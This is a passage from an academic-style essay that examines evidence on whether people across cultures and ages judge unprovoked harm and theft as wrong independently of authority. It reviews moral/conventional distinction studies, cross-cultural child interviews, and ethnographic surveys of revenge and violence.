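| Abusing soldiers in training | 9% | 58% | 49% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% | 39% |
| Hitting at school | 14% | 52% | 38% |
| Whipping a sailor | 6% | 22% | 16% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% | 14% |
| Pulling hair at school | 4% | 14% | 10% |

The last column follows from the other two because every respondent answered both questions. Only 9% accepted the training abuse when it was forbidden, so at most 9% accepted it both times, and at least 49% accepted it only when it was not forbidden. For those people, whether a harmful act was wrong depended on what the authorities had said. The remaining pair, about funeral cannibalism, tested whether strong emotion makes people generalize their judgments, and tells us little about harm.

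The survey's respondents were volunteers who had followed a link, and the order of its two pages affected the answers to most of the scenarios, which Kelly and colleagues admit they don't know how to interpret. It also had no scenario about theft, so it adds no evidence about stealing. Despite these weaknesses, the differences are too large to put down to chance, and some of them concern ordinary hitting, where the results are harder to dismiss than those for whipping.

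### Punishment, permission and justified harm

Rosas (2012), in *Mistakes to Avoid in Attacking the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, answers that four of the scenarios describe punishment. The drunken sailor in both whipping pairs, the disruptive pupil and the abused prisoner have all done something wrong. People who favour corporal punishment may think that it is legitimate only when the proper authority allows it, and also that no authority could make it right to hurt an innocent person. Rosas admits that this guess about people's attitudes still needs to be tested by experiment. But it is plausible, and it removes these cases from the argument about unprovoked harm.

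Rosas's other reply covers all six pairs about authority, including the two schoolyard ones. He calls them mixed-domain situations, Turiel and his colleagues' term for cases where a moral rule conflicts with an authority's rule, as when a father tells his son to steal flowers from a neighbour's garden. Someone who says that hitting is OK when the school permits it may only mean that it breaks no school rule. Rosas suggests asking instead whether the act breaks the authority's rule and, separately, whether it is wrong in any other sense.

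The ambiguity is real, but this reply may also weaken the evidence from children. In the standard interview, researchers ask children whether hitting would be right if the teacher said the school had no rule against it. If a teacher's permission turns a story into a mixed case, the standard question also describes a mixed case, and children's answers would be no better evidence than the adults'. A defender of the task would have to explain why four-year-olds usually take "right" in the moral sense when half of the adults took "OK" in the legal sense.

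Rosas prefers a method that Larry Nucci, another of Turiel's collaborators, used with religious children and teenagers. Nucci asked whether it would be wrong for religious authorities to remove a rule. More than 90% of Catholic youths said it would be wrong to remove rules against acts such as stealing and harming others, but only 40% said the same about the Pope removing rules on religious or sexual behaviour. Among Orthodox Jews and fundamentalist Christians, between 80% and 90% said religious authorities would be wrong to change moral rules, and about 90% said it would be wrong even for God to do so. Unlike Kelly and colleagues' survey, these figures cover theft. But Nucci asked whether it would be wrong to abolish a rule, which is a different question from whether the act would be wrong afterwards. Abolishing the rule about which side of the road to drive on would be wrong, because people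 would die, yet that rule is a convention.

Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009), in *The morality of harm*, repeated part of the survey with some changes and also asked people to explain their answers. They hypothesized that people treat harm as wrong regardless of authority only if it involves injustice or a violation of someone's rights, and they report that the answers and explanations largely confirmed this. On this view, someone can think it is wrong everywhere for a bully to bruise a person and still let the army decide whether to allow a training exercise that causes bruises but serves a purpose.

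A later paper supports the idea that people treat harm differently when it serves a purpose. Piazza, Sousa and Holbrook (2013), in *Authority dependence and judgments of utilitarian harm*, had people judge the physical abuse of a prisoner during an interrogation that might help prevent terrorist attacks. Whether the military authority had prohibited or prescribed the abuse significantly affected their judgments.

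### The answer from Stich, Fessler and Kelly

Stich and colleagues replied that their critics had attacked a claim they never made. They had disputed only the generalization that people who consider an act both harmful and wrong will also consider it wrong everywhere and whatever the authorities say. They had not said that most adults fail to see harm as morally wrong. If the generalization were true, almost nobody would reject an act in one version of a scenario and accept it in the other, but many people did so in the original survey, and some did in the repetition.

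Fewer people changed their answers about whipping and slavery in the repetition, though. When asked about whipping at different dates, 41% of the original respondents rejected the modern case and accepted the old one, compared with 16% in the repetition. The share who changed their answer when an authority allowed the act fell from 17.5% to 3% for whipping and from 5% to zero for slavery. The results for military training were identical, and those for prisoner abuse were nearly so. Stich and colleagues note that the second study had only a fifth to a sixth as many people per item, which may explain the differences. I suspect the true figures for whipping are lower than the first survey suggested, but the training result held up in both studies.

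They also argue that the appeal to rights explains less than it seems to. Some rights are local and depend on the authorities. At the time, a 15-year-old could get a driving licence in New Zealand but not in India. If Sousa and colleagues mean rights of this kind, their hypothesis is false, because a parliament can change such rights. If they mean rights that hold everywhere and that nobody can take away, anyone who believes that an act violates such a right must, to be consistent, think it wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say. The hypothesis would then amount to the claim that people are consistent, and it would apply just as well to rights violations that hurt nobody.

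This is a good argument against treating harm as what sets moral judgments apart, but a weaker one against the idea that people distinguish justified from unjustified harm. Respondents may firmly believe that nobody should hurt others without good reason, yet let authorities decide what counts as a good reason in an army or on a ship. But defenders of Turiel who make this reply have to say in advance which harms they consider unjust. If they call a harm unjust only after finding that people condemn it everywhere, no result could count against their view.

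### Hitting for no reason

The narrower prohibition on unprovoked harm excludes self-defence, retaliation and punishment from the start, which rules out the cases of the whipped sailors, the spanked pupil and the abused prisoner. The soldiers in training have provoked nobody, but they are volunteers in an elite unit and the exercise is supposed to help them, so it isn't much like an attack. Slavery is at least as much a case of domination as of harm, and respondents hardly distinguished between the two periods.

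Rosas is right that the two remaining schoolyard scenarios are the toughest challenge, because the children hurt in them are only victims. Hair-pulling is no great problem, since 86% of adults still rejected it when no rule forbade it, but only 48% rejected hitting in the same case. Rosas takes this strange gap between two similar acts as a sign that something the researchers didn't control affected how people understood the stories, and that may be so. But the five pairs that Stich and colleagues compare with the repetition don't include hitting, so the exchange between the two sides never settled the result that matters most here. Asking Rosas's two questions about hitting in a new survey would be cheap and would probably show whether those adults were thinking of school rules.

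For now, one odd result from an internet survey of adults doesn't outweigh several decades of interviews with children. I think premise 2 is probably true of unprovoked hitting, at least for children of about four and older in the communities that researchers have studied most. It is probably also true of plain cases of stealing, though teachers and parents can change who owns what. Researchers have studied domination much less because their standard stories are about children who hit, steal or break things, not about a child who controls the playground through threats alone.

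The survey suggests that this independence from authority will have only a limited effect outside the interview. A ship's officer can't make it right to flog a man for nothing, but he can decide that drunkenness on watch is an offence and that flogging is the penalty. So someone who firmly believes that unprovoked harm is wrong, whatever the authorities say, may still let them decide what counts as provocation.

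## Whether children in different cultures judge harm alike

Most of the children whose judgments researchers have studied closely live in North America or Western Europe. According to Premise 3, however, the core prohibitions agree across cultures in content and scope. Researchers have tested this by presenting stories about harm and broken conventions in other countries and comparing the answers. The results started a dispute that has lasted nearly forty years, though the two sides disagree least about hitting.

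### Bhubaneswar and Chicago

The anthropologist Richard Shweder published the study that began the dispute in 1987, with Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller. They wrote 39 very short stories in which someone breaks a rule held in India, the United States or both. They then interviewed children aged 5 to 13 and adults in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago, and in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in the eastern Indian state of Orissa. In Bhubaneswar they spoke to Brahmans and to members of "untouchable" castes. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who later worked with Shweder, puts the total at 600 interviews.

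The interviewers asked whether each act was wrong, whether it would be acceptable in a society where people do it all the time, and whether a majority could change the rule. The last two questions serve much the same purpose as Turiel's questions about generalization and authority. The typical verdicts on five of the stories were as follows:

| Story | Bhubaneswar | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| A man walks up to a sleeping dog and kicks it | Wrong | Wrong |
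| A father promises his son a pen for good exam results, then gives him nothing | Wrong | Wrong |
| A widow eats fish several times a week | Wrong | Acceptable |
| An eldest son has his hair cut and eats chicken the day after his father dies | Wrong | Acceptable |
| A wife goes to the cinema alone after her husband has threatened to beat her for it, and he beats her | Acceptable | Wrong |

The Brahmans considered the son's haircut and chicken dinner one of the worst acts in the set. They also tended to think that the rules about food and mourning applied everywhere and that no majority could change them, answers that count as moral in Turiel's task. Shweder concluded that people in Bhubaneswar hardly think in terms of convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Haidt argued that Turiel's definition of morality in terms of harm, injustice and rights "does not travel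 well".

Of these five stories, the one about a man kicking a dog comes closest to unprovoked harm, and both groups condemned him. The wife-beating story is the only one in which the Indian respondents accepted an injury that the Americans rejected. It falls outside the narrow prohibition because those who accept the beating see it as punishment for disobedience. It is also a case of domination, since the husband tries to control his wife by threatening her before he hits her.

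Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same volume that the two groups disagreed about the facts. Many people in Bhubaneswar believed that the son's behaviour would keep his father's soul from salvation, and that a widow who eats fish risks offending her dead husband's spirit. An American who believed these things might condemn both acts. On this reading, both groups agree that a son shouldn't injure his father, but the Chicagoans don't believe that the dead father still exists to be injured.

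This reply explains the food and mourning stories well. But if any consequence that people believe in can count as harm, a defender of Turiel can find harm behind almost every prohibition, and the theory that morality concerns harm no longer rules anything out. The reply also explains the wife-beating story less well, because both groups can see that the beating hurts the wife, though they may disagree about what beatings do for a marriage.

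*Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* (2011) mentions a 1992 study by Madden that disputes Shweder's result itself.

### Stories without a victim

One way to test the reply is to ask whether people still condemn an act when they don't think it hurts anyone. Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias did this in 1993 with stories about acts that were disgusting or disrespectful but had no obvious victim. In one, a car kills a family's dog and the family cooks and eats it. In another, a woman cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with it. They interviewed 360 people, 120 each in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. Each city's group had equal numbers of children and adults and of richer and poorer people.

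Well-off adults in Philadelphia mostly treated these acts as breaches of convention, while poorer people in Recife mostly treated them as moral offences. Social class made a bigger difference than city, and children moralized more than adults. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for whether each person thought the act had harmed someone, so perceived harm can't fully explain them.

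The same interviews included two stories of Turiel's type, in which a girl pushes a boy off a swing and a boy goes to school without his uniform. Philadelphians of all ages and classes distinguished sharply between them. Poor children in Recife were no more tolerant of pushing than the Philadelphians, but they did not make this distinction because they thought going without the uniform was wrong everywhere too.

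Renatas Berniūnas, a psychologist in Vilnius, looked for the same thing in Mongolia in a 2016 study with Vilius Dranseika and Paulo Sousa. They used stories from five areas that Haidt considers moral: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Participants gave the moral pattern of answers in all five.

Researchers working in Chinese face the additional problem of choosing a word for "moral". Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) hypothesized that Chinese participants would not separate moral norms, *daode*, from conventional ones, because of the continuing influence of Confucianism. A year earlier, the same researchers had found that Mandarin speakers distinguish less between immoral and uncivilized behaviour than Americans do between the corresponding English terms. Someone who uses one word for both cruelty and bad manners does not necessarily take cruelty lightly, and may instead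 take manners very seriously.

The dispute thus conflates two questions: whether people in other cultures treat more than harm as a moral matter, and whether people in any culture fail to condemn unprovoked harm. Shweder and Haidt have good evidence that many people do the first, which damages Turiel's definition of morality. Premise 3, however, depends on the second question. If Brahmans condemn both the man who kicks the dog and the widow who eats fish, they have more prohibitions than Chicagoans, but both groups condemn unprovoked harm.

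### The standard interview in four countries

A more recent comparison, of children only, at first seems to go against premise 3. Yazdi's dissertation, *The Role of Culture in the Development of Prejudice and Moral Reasoning* (2022), describes interviews with 268 children aged five to ten in Canada, India, Iran and Korea. She and seven colleagues published this part as a journal article in 2026.

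The 80 Canadian children lived in a small district of British Columbia, and the 31 Korean children went to a primary school in Seoul. The 84 Iranian children came from Tehran and a nearby industrial city. In India, Yazdi's team tested 73 children at a charitable school in Gujarat, where four fifths of the families earned less than $2,000 a year.

All the children heard the same seven stories. Three were about acts that researchers usually classify as moral: a child shoves another, calls another a bad name, or takes another's drawing and rips it up. The other four were about conventions: a child puts his shoes on the lunch table, wears a bathing suit to school, calls his teacher by her first name, or leaves toys on the classroom floor. Children rated each act from 1 (very, very bad) to 6 (very, very good). They then said whether it would be all right in a faraway country, if there were no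 rule against it, or if everyone else did it.

| | Canada | India | Iran | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rating of moral transgressions | 1.81 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.28 |
| Estimated rating of conventional transgressions | 2.31 | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.62 |
| Moral: all right in a faraway country | 10% | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| Conventional: all right in a faraway country | 22% | 8% | 9% | 3% |
| Moral: all right if there is no rule | 34% | 22% | 14% | 7% |
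| Conventional: all right if there is no rule | 48% | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Moral: all right if everyone does it | 10% | 25% | 4% | 14% |
| Conventional: all right if everyone does it | 19% | 34% | 6% | 33% |

Only the Canadian children reliably distinguished the two kinds of act on every measure. The Indian children did not reliably distinguish them on any of the three questions about circumstances, although the older ones rated the moral transgressions as worse. The Korean children did so on only one of those questions, and the Iranian children rated the two kinds almost identically.

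The comparison between countries is weaker than this suggests. A gap can be statistically significant in one country but not in another even when the two gaps don't reliably differ, particularly when one country contributed only 31 children. When Yazdi put all four groups into a single model, only the Iranian gap in ratings was clearly smaller than the Canadian one. The Korean result also depended heavily on one story. Korean children rated calling a teacher by her first name 1.06 on average, close to the worst possible rating, while the other three conventions averaged between 1.87 and 1.97. Yazdi relates this to the importance of politeness and respect for elders in Korea. But teachers were in the room during testing in India and Korea, which may have discouraged children from saying that such rudeness was fine.

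The children's ratings of the moral transgressions themselves matter more for premise 3. Children in India, Iran and Korea judged these transgressions more severely than the Canadians did. They showed no clear distinction because they also judged shoes on tables and bathing suits in class severely, much like the poor children in Recife who objected to the missing uniform. Reporting only the size of the gap could imply that Iranian children care less about shoving than Canadians do, when their ratings suggest the opposite.

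In 34% of cases, the Canadian children said that a moral transgression would be all right if there were no rule against it, a higher share than in any of the other countries. They drew the clearest distinction but were also the least firm about authority independence. The figure covers all three stories, and children may have been more willing to excuse name-calling than shoving. Some may also have taken "okay" to mean "allowed at that school", the ambiguity that Rosas pointed out in the survey of adults. Even so, a third is a surprisingly large share for children of this age in a country much like those where Turiel's task has worked best.

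### Conventions chosen for Iran

Yazdi suspected that the problem lay in the stories. In Iran, the state enforces religious rules about dress, so wearing a bathing suit to school could bring legal trouble as well as disapproval. Children may also think that calling a teacher by her first name hurts her because it is disrespectful. If Iranian children see these acts as illegal, sinful or hurtful, the acts are poor examples of convention in Iran.

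She therefore asked three developmental researchers with long experience of Iran and six adults living there to help choose better examples. They chose four customs that are unrelated to religion and carry no legal penalty if broken. The stories describe a girl who sits with her back to her grandmother, a boy who wears house slippers to a party, a boy who walks into a friend's living room in his shoes, and a girl who drinks water in front of guests without offering them any. Four other stories are about religious practice, such as eating ice cream in front of people who are fasting or telling a joke during prayer.

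A new group of 63 Iranian children, aged 5 to 14, heard these eight stories along with the original seven. They rated breaches of the Iranian customs as 0.44 points more acceptable than the moral transgressions, nearly the same gap as the Canadians had shown. They also thought these breaches more permissible in a faraway country, if no rule forbade them, or if everyone else did the same. They often mentioned injury when explaining why the moral transgressions were wrong, and were more likely to mention social order when explaining breaches of convention. They mentioned disrespect for both.

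Yazdi concludes that Iranian children do distinguish morality from convention when researchers use suitable examples. Her evidence supports this, but the choice of stories makes it weaker than the difference in ratings suggests. If advisers choose customs that nobody is punished for breaking, children will probably rate breaking them as less serious. As in the earlier objection, the children may then only be distinguishing serious offences from minor ones.

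The seven original stories help to answer that objection. Children in this second group again rated the original conventional transgressions as very bad, almost exactly as bad as the moral ones. Yet they were more willing to accept the conventional ones under all three changes of circumstance. They evidently thought that rules and customs determine whether wearing a bathing suit to school is wrong in a way that they don't for shoving. Fitton and Dowker had found no such difference when they matched transgressions for seriousness. The match for seriousness in Yazdi's study is imperfect, because ratings so close to the bottom of the scale may not show differences in how bad children think the acts are.

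The same result complicates her explanation of the first study. If the original stories could reveal the distinction in this group, unsuitable stories can't be the only reason they didn't reveal it in the first. Age may also explain the difference, since the second group was on average ten years old, about two and a half years older than the first Iranian group. Yazdi suggests that hearing a wider range of stories and questions may also have affected the children's answers.

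Religious transgressions fell in between. Children rated them as badly as moral transgressions and were more likely to say there should be a law against them. But they thought them more permissible where no rule existed or in a faraway country. They also made more allowance for foreigners and non-Muslims who broke religious rules or Iranian customs than for those who committed moral transgressions. They thus treated the prohibition on shoving as binding on everyone, unlike the requirement to wash before prayer.

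Yazdi varied the nationality and religion of the child who shoves, but not of the child who is shoved. The study therefore doesn't show whether Iranian and Canadian children who think that even foreigners mustn't shove people would be as strict when the victim is a foreigner. When Handley and Mathew varied the victim's group in their study of Kenyan herders, approval changed with it.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites the published version of Yazdi's study for its statement that most children everywhere consider unprovoked violence wrong. Four countries are rather few to support "everywhere", and Yazdi notes that her team tested only children in urban, developed places, not in remote or rural societies. The only physical attack in the stories was a shove, and no story was about theft alone. In the closest one, a girl takes a drawing and rips it up in front of its owner, so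 a child hearing it could object to the cruelty or the destruction without giving much thought to the taking.

### Nigeria, Korea, Hong Kong, Zambia and Brazil

Researchers had already taken the interview outside the West several times. Hollos, Leis and Turiel reported on Ijo children and adolescents in Nigeria in 1986, and Song, Smetana and Kim reported on Korean children in 1987. Zimba published a study of Zambia in 1994. According to *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction*, these countries are among those where researchers have found the distinction. Yau and Smetana interviewed 61 preschoolers in Hong Kong for a 2003 study and also found that children treated moral transgressions as more serious and less dependent on authority than conventional ones. A 1996 study by Nucci and two colleagues in northeastern Brazil bears less directly on harm because it mainly examined which matters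 children consider their own to decide.

These researchers adapted their stories to local life, as Yazdi later did in Iran. Adapted stories are better for detecting the distinction within one society but worse for comparing its strength between societies, since Zambian and Korean children did not judge the same acts. This matters little when asking whether children anywhere fail to condemn unprovoked harm. A more serious limitation is that Turiel, Smetana or Nucci, who all had a theory to defend, took part in every one of these studies except the Zambian one.

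The findings also vary. According to Yazdi, research outside the West shows differences in how children judge religious, conventional and moral acts. For instance, she cites Nisan's 1987 study, in which Muslim Arab children wanted laws against some social violations. As in Recife and Tehran, the variation was in which acts other than harm children treated as moral issues.

Helwig, who co-wrote the 1987 reply to Shweder, has since compared children in rural China, urban China and Canada. Science News' *Morality Play* describes how a Chinese village boy reacted to a story in which a mother tells her son that she loves him less because he pushed another child. The boy thought the son would be miserable and doubt that his mother cared about him, and children in the other two places generally agreed. Helwig told the magazine that he had found remarkably little cultural variation, and he counts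 disapproval of harming others among children's universal concerns. But the story is about how mothers should discipline a child, so the agreement is only indirect evidence of how children judge pushing.

There is even less evidence about stealing. In *How U.S. And Chinese children talk about personal, moral and conventional choices*, Zhao and Kushnir showed pictures to 62 five- to seven-year-olds in the two countries and asked them to tell stories about a character facing a choice. In the moral case, the choice was between sharing and stealing. They describe children across cultures as agreeing that moral actions are obligatory and differing more about conventions. But the study can't establish that children everywhere reject theft, because the sample was small and sharing differs from stealing in more than ownership.

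### Sharing follows local adults

Children in different cultures follow different norms of sharing and cooperation, so agreement among them about harm would be notable.

House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, tested 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies, which ranged from foragers to city dwellers. Each participant could keep two rewards, or keep one and give the other to an absent, anonymous person of about the same age. Before choosing, participants watched a video of a local adult talking about the two options. In the neutral version, the adult said both were OK.

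After the neutral video, 54% of American adults chose to share. Among the Hadza foragers of Tanzania and the Shuar of Ecuador, only 20% did. Adults were more likely to share if they thought generosity was correct, and also if other people in their society tended to think so. Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight, and reliably resembled them from about ten.

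In six of the societies, other children saw a video in which the adult said that sharing was right and keeping both rewards was wrong, or the reverse. Children shared more if they heard sharing praised and less if they heard it criticized. The societies did not differ noticeably in how this sensitivity changed with age. So children who respond to norms in much the same way can develop different sharing habits because the adults around them favour different norms.

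Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, found a similar development in fairness and trustworthiness among 413 children aged 5 to 13 in the urban United States, Canada, Peru, rural Uganda and Shuar communities in Ecuador. The children played games in which they could win or give up sweets. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* reports that the youngest mostly tried to get as much as possible for themselves wherever they lived. Between about eight and thirteen, children's choices moved towards what their own community considered right. In some places, they became more willing to share with strangers or to turn down an unfair advantage. Shuar children concentrated on wasting nothing, which their community values.

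Studies of harm and studies of sharing measure different things, so their results don't establish that norms against harm converge across cultures while norms of sharing diverge. A child in a sharing study has to give up a sweet, whereas a child in a harm study only has to tell an interviewer that shoving is wrong. Children everywhere might endorse the same norm but follow it to very different degrees. Duke University notes that children often knew that honesty was right before they consistently acted on it.

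Personal sacrifice can't explain the whole contrast, because Amir and colleagues also asked 163 children and 86 adults what people ought to do, and their judgments varied between societies as well. The exception was forgiveness, since children and adults in all five places strongly agreed that people should forgive accidental mistakes. This is close to the agreement about harm, because excusing accidents and condemning deliberate shoving both depend on what the person meant to do.

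Even within one society, young children may not put unfairness in the same category as hitting. Yucel, Drell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Young children do not perceive distributional fairness as a moral norm* that an understanding of fair sharing develops late and varies between cultures, although researchers usually count it as moral without testing whether children do. Two later studies at Michigan State University compared how four-year-olds and adults judge unfairness and other violations, such as physical harm. DeJong (2026) reports in *Unfairness isn’t morally wrong to preschoolers (or adults) in most cases* that the four-year-olds did not clearly see unfairness as a moral violation unless the researchers drew their attention to the harm it did.

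## Violence that communities permit or require

Most children say it is wrong to shove somebody for no reason, but many adults believe that a man should sometimes hurt or even kill someone, and their communities may shame him if he refuses. Feuds, floggings and wars are therefore a much harder test of premise 3, the claim of agreement across cultures, than a playground shove. We can learn little about these cases from interviews with six-year-olds and more from anthropologists' accounts of adult life, although anthropologists rarely set out to compare norms against harm.

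### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used such accounts to test the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. For example, two people who want the same fruit tree can avoid a fight if both accept that it belongs to whoever had it first. Curry and colleagues used game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, to derive seven behaviours that they expected people everywhere to consider good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting other people's property.

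The researchers searched the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies, for passages on ethics and norms in 60 societies worldwide. Each society had at least 1,200 pages in the archive and had been studied by at least one trained ethnographer who lived there for more than a year. Two authors judged whether each of the 3,460 paragraphs found described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the relevant paragraphs.

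The coders recorded 962 moral evaluations, and 961 were positive. The exception was an ethnographer's report that people in Chuuk, in the Pacific, admired open theft because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. But the coders found approval of respect for property in seven other paragraphs about Chuuk. Across the 60 societies, they found approval of respect for property in 90%, of helping relatives in 78%, of bravery in 53% and of dividing disputed goods in 15%. They found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, so some of the gaps probably reflect what ethnographers happened to write down. The lower figures don't mean that the other societies rejected these behaviours.

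This is good evidence against the idea that societies might value almost anything, but much weaker evidence about harm, because none of the seven behaviours is refraining from hurting people. The coding instructions listed some kinds of violence as examples of cooperation. Avenging a dead relative counted as helping one's family, seeking revenge for an injury counted as reciprocity, and going to war to defend one's group counted as helping the group. If an ethnographer reported that people praised a man for killing his brother's murderer, coders would have recorded this as another case of people considering cooperation good.

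The coding also provides little information about norms towards outsiders. For property, coders had instructions to look for disapproval of stealing "from your group at least". People who never rob their neighbours but regularly raid other groups would therefore still count as respecting property. Similarly, ethnographers may record strong solidarity within a village without saying how the villagers think outsiders should be treated.

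The coders also didn't measure how strongly people held each value or which one prevailed in a conflict. Curry and colleagues had the impression that revenge was an overwhelming duty in some societies, while in others people put the unity of the group first. If so, societies can share all seven values and still disagree about whether a man should avenge his murdered brother. Their supplement also lists an older survey in six countries, including India, Iran and Italy, which found general agreement on how far people should tolerate various offences and how severely officials should punish them. But all six were states with courts and police, so the survey doesn't show how people weigh revenge where they have to enforce norms themselves.

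### A computer reads 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the analysis to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each kind of cooperation, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and used a computer to count them in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive indexes under ethics. From these counts, they estimated that respect for property was a moral value in 78% of the societies, heroism in 81% and fairness in 47%.

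These percentages are rough. On paragraphs from the original 60 societies, the program's results matched the human coders' about 80% of the time, mainly because most paragraphs contained none of the values. It flagged 579 paragraphs for family values, of which 469 were wrong, while the coders found only 138. It found fairness in 58% of those 60 societies, compared with 15% for the coders. Because it only counts words, it can't distinguish passages that praise what they describe from passages that condemn it. The larger sample makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual, but it adds almost no evidence about the prohibition of harm.

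The passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves are more informative. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting. They have no duels or wrestling matches in which a man can prove himself. Their heroes are healers, and a man with a violent temper is a misfit. Another ethnographer reported that a Pashtun man has a duty to respond to a serious insult, that killing is the proper response, and that an unavenged murder stains the honour of the victim's family.

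### Violence that people think is right

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai built a general theory on cases like the Pashtun one. In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), they argue that people commit much of the world's violence because they believe it is right, and that they use it to create, maintain, honour or end relationships. For example, parents hit children to correct them, men fight to defend their honour, elders put young people through painful initiations, families pursue feuds, and soldiers kill for their country. On this view, violence is not mainly a failure of self-control or a lack of moral feeling. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science bases its remark about honour and orders on this book.

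Revenge, at least, has been common enough to fit the theory. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of ethnographies in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. In another, 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate, including 38 that considered it a moral duty. The other 78 did not accept it, so kin-group vengeance is far from universal. Curry and colleagues also note that most cultures with data bring up children to be tough, which in this research includes being aggressive as well as enduring hardship.

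We can't directly infer what people prohibit from a theory of why they are violent. An executioner may believe that he is doing his duty and also believe that killing is normally wrong. Fiske and Rai's cases show that some societies permit some violence, which few people dispute. Whether these cases also refute a universal prohibition on unprovoked harm depends on how we understand the exceptions.

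### A default with exceptions

Perhaps people everywhere assume by default that hurting someone is wrong, but allow exceptions. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom guessed that anyone who walked up to a person and punched him in the face would have a lot to answer for in any community in the world. He called this an intuition and noted that he is not an anthropologist. His example illustrates the idea of a default, because a punch, unlike a handshake, needs a justification. The !Kung and the Pashtun could share this default but disagree about whether an insult is justification enough.

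Curry and colleagues replied that there is no such default. They think people condemn harm when it undermines cooperation and approve of it when it supports cooperation, as punishment and self-defence can. They expect people to be morally neutral about harm where neither side can gain by cooperating, as in some conflicts between groups. The two views agree about most everyday cases but differ about enemies with whom nobody hopes to make peace. People who kill such an enemy should still feel that they need a reason if Bloom is right, but may not if Curry and colleagues are. The survey of 60 societies doesn't show which view is right, because nobody coded attitudes to harm.

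The idea of a default is empty if "justified" just means "approved by the community". Every society would then prohibit unjustified harm, even one whose members beat servants for fun, because they would regard those beatings as justified. Like Turiel's defenders, someone who believes in the default must therefore say in advance what can count as a justification and what evidence would prove them wrong. For instance, if harm needs a reason, people should withdraw their approval when the reason turns out to be false. Suppose a man kills to avenge his brother, then learns that he killed the wrong person. His neighbours should now think he did wrong. If they didn't mind, or had never cared why he killed, that would count against the default in that society.

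The prohibition here covers only unprovoked harm, so it passes the first part of this test. Flogging a thief is not a counterexample, and duels over insults may not be either. But duels show how much the protection it gives depends on what people count as provocation. If a community lets a man attack anyone who looks at him disrespectfully, the prohibition still exists but gives people little protection.

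Initiation is a harder case because the initiates have done nothing wrong. One could argue that the pain is for their benefit, much as American adults in an earlier survey accepted rough training for elite soldiers. That argument is reasonable if the initiates want the status the ritual gives them, but less so if they are small children who can't refuse.

Feuds are a greater problem because the person killed in revenge may be the murderer's brother or cousin, who has hurt nobody. The avengers may answer that a family is responsible for what its members do. Curry and colleagues' coding instructions list this kind of shared responsibility as a way of helping one's family or group. But if a cousin's actions count as provocation, a prohibition on unprovoked harm no longer protects everyone who has done no harm.

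The victims of a raid may not even share responsibility for a wrong. The Turkana raid the Pokot partly for wealth and bragging rights, neither of which requires the victim or his relatives to have done anything. Alfano and colleagues quote an account of the Bedouin that similarly describes stealing an enemy's cattle as an exploit to be proud of, not as robbery. The norm doesn't cover these victims, or covers them much less, and it is hard to see this as one more exception for provocation.

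A community can also admire violence while regretting it. In an account of Montenegrin feuds that Alfano and colleagues quote, people outside a feud badly wanted order restored but deeply respected a clan that kept seeking revenge. Perhaps they saw killing as a serious wrong that honour sometimes requires, which would support the idea of a default norm against harm. Or they may just have wanted to live somewhere safer.

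Fiske and Rai's cases are consistent with the first grade of universality, since a society can practise all of these kinds of violence and still prohibit unprovoked harm among its own members. But they are strong evidence that the prohibition doesn't protect the same people everywhere. They are equally strong evidence that its force varies, because a Pashtun or Montenegrin man may have to choose between obeying it and upholding his family's honour.

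### Wrongs that are distant or approved

Ethnographers usually describe the values of a community as a whole. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) reports how individuals judge harm, based on interviews with 237 adults, 30 to 49 from each of seven places. Five were small-scale societies: the Tsimane' and the Shuar in South America, villagers on Yasawa in Fiji, the Karo Batak in Indonesia and the Sursurunga in Melanesia. The sixth was a Ukrainian village, and the seventh combined two Californian cities.

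Everyone heard seven stories in which a man does something seriously wrong:

- He steals a stranger's money.
- He beats his wife without provocation.
- He hits and injures a friend who has hurt him by accident.
- He cheats a stranger at a market.
- He spreads a false rumour that a rival is a thief.
- He starts a fight and bribes a witness to blame the other man.
- He rapes a woman he doesn't know.

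Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". Averaged over the seven stories, 95.2% rated the act bad or extremely bad, and nobody accepted more than one of the acts. This is probably the most direct evidence that adults in very different societies agree about which acts are wrong, and unlike most of the research on children, it includes a plain case of theft. The victim was a stranger in three of the stories, so people's disapproval evidently extends beyond friends and relatives. However, this average could hide disagreement about a particular story. If all the exceptions concerned the same story, about a third of the participants would have failed to condemn that act.

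The interviewers then asked participants to rate each act three more times, imagining first that a local authority had said it was "not bad", then that it had happened long ago, and finally that it had happened far away in another society. Social domain theory predicts that these changes should not affect judgments of harm, injustice or violations of rights. Fessler and colleagues expected people to become more lenient. They reasoned that condemning a wrongdoer is risky, since he or his allies may retaliate. They also reasoned that it is mostly useful close to home, where it can deter people from wronging you and make you a more attractive partner, and that it brings little benefit when the wrongdoer died centuries ago.

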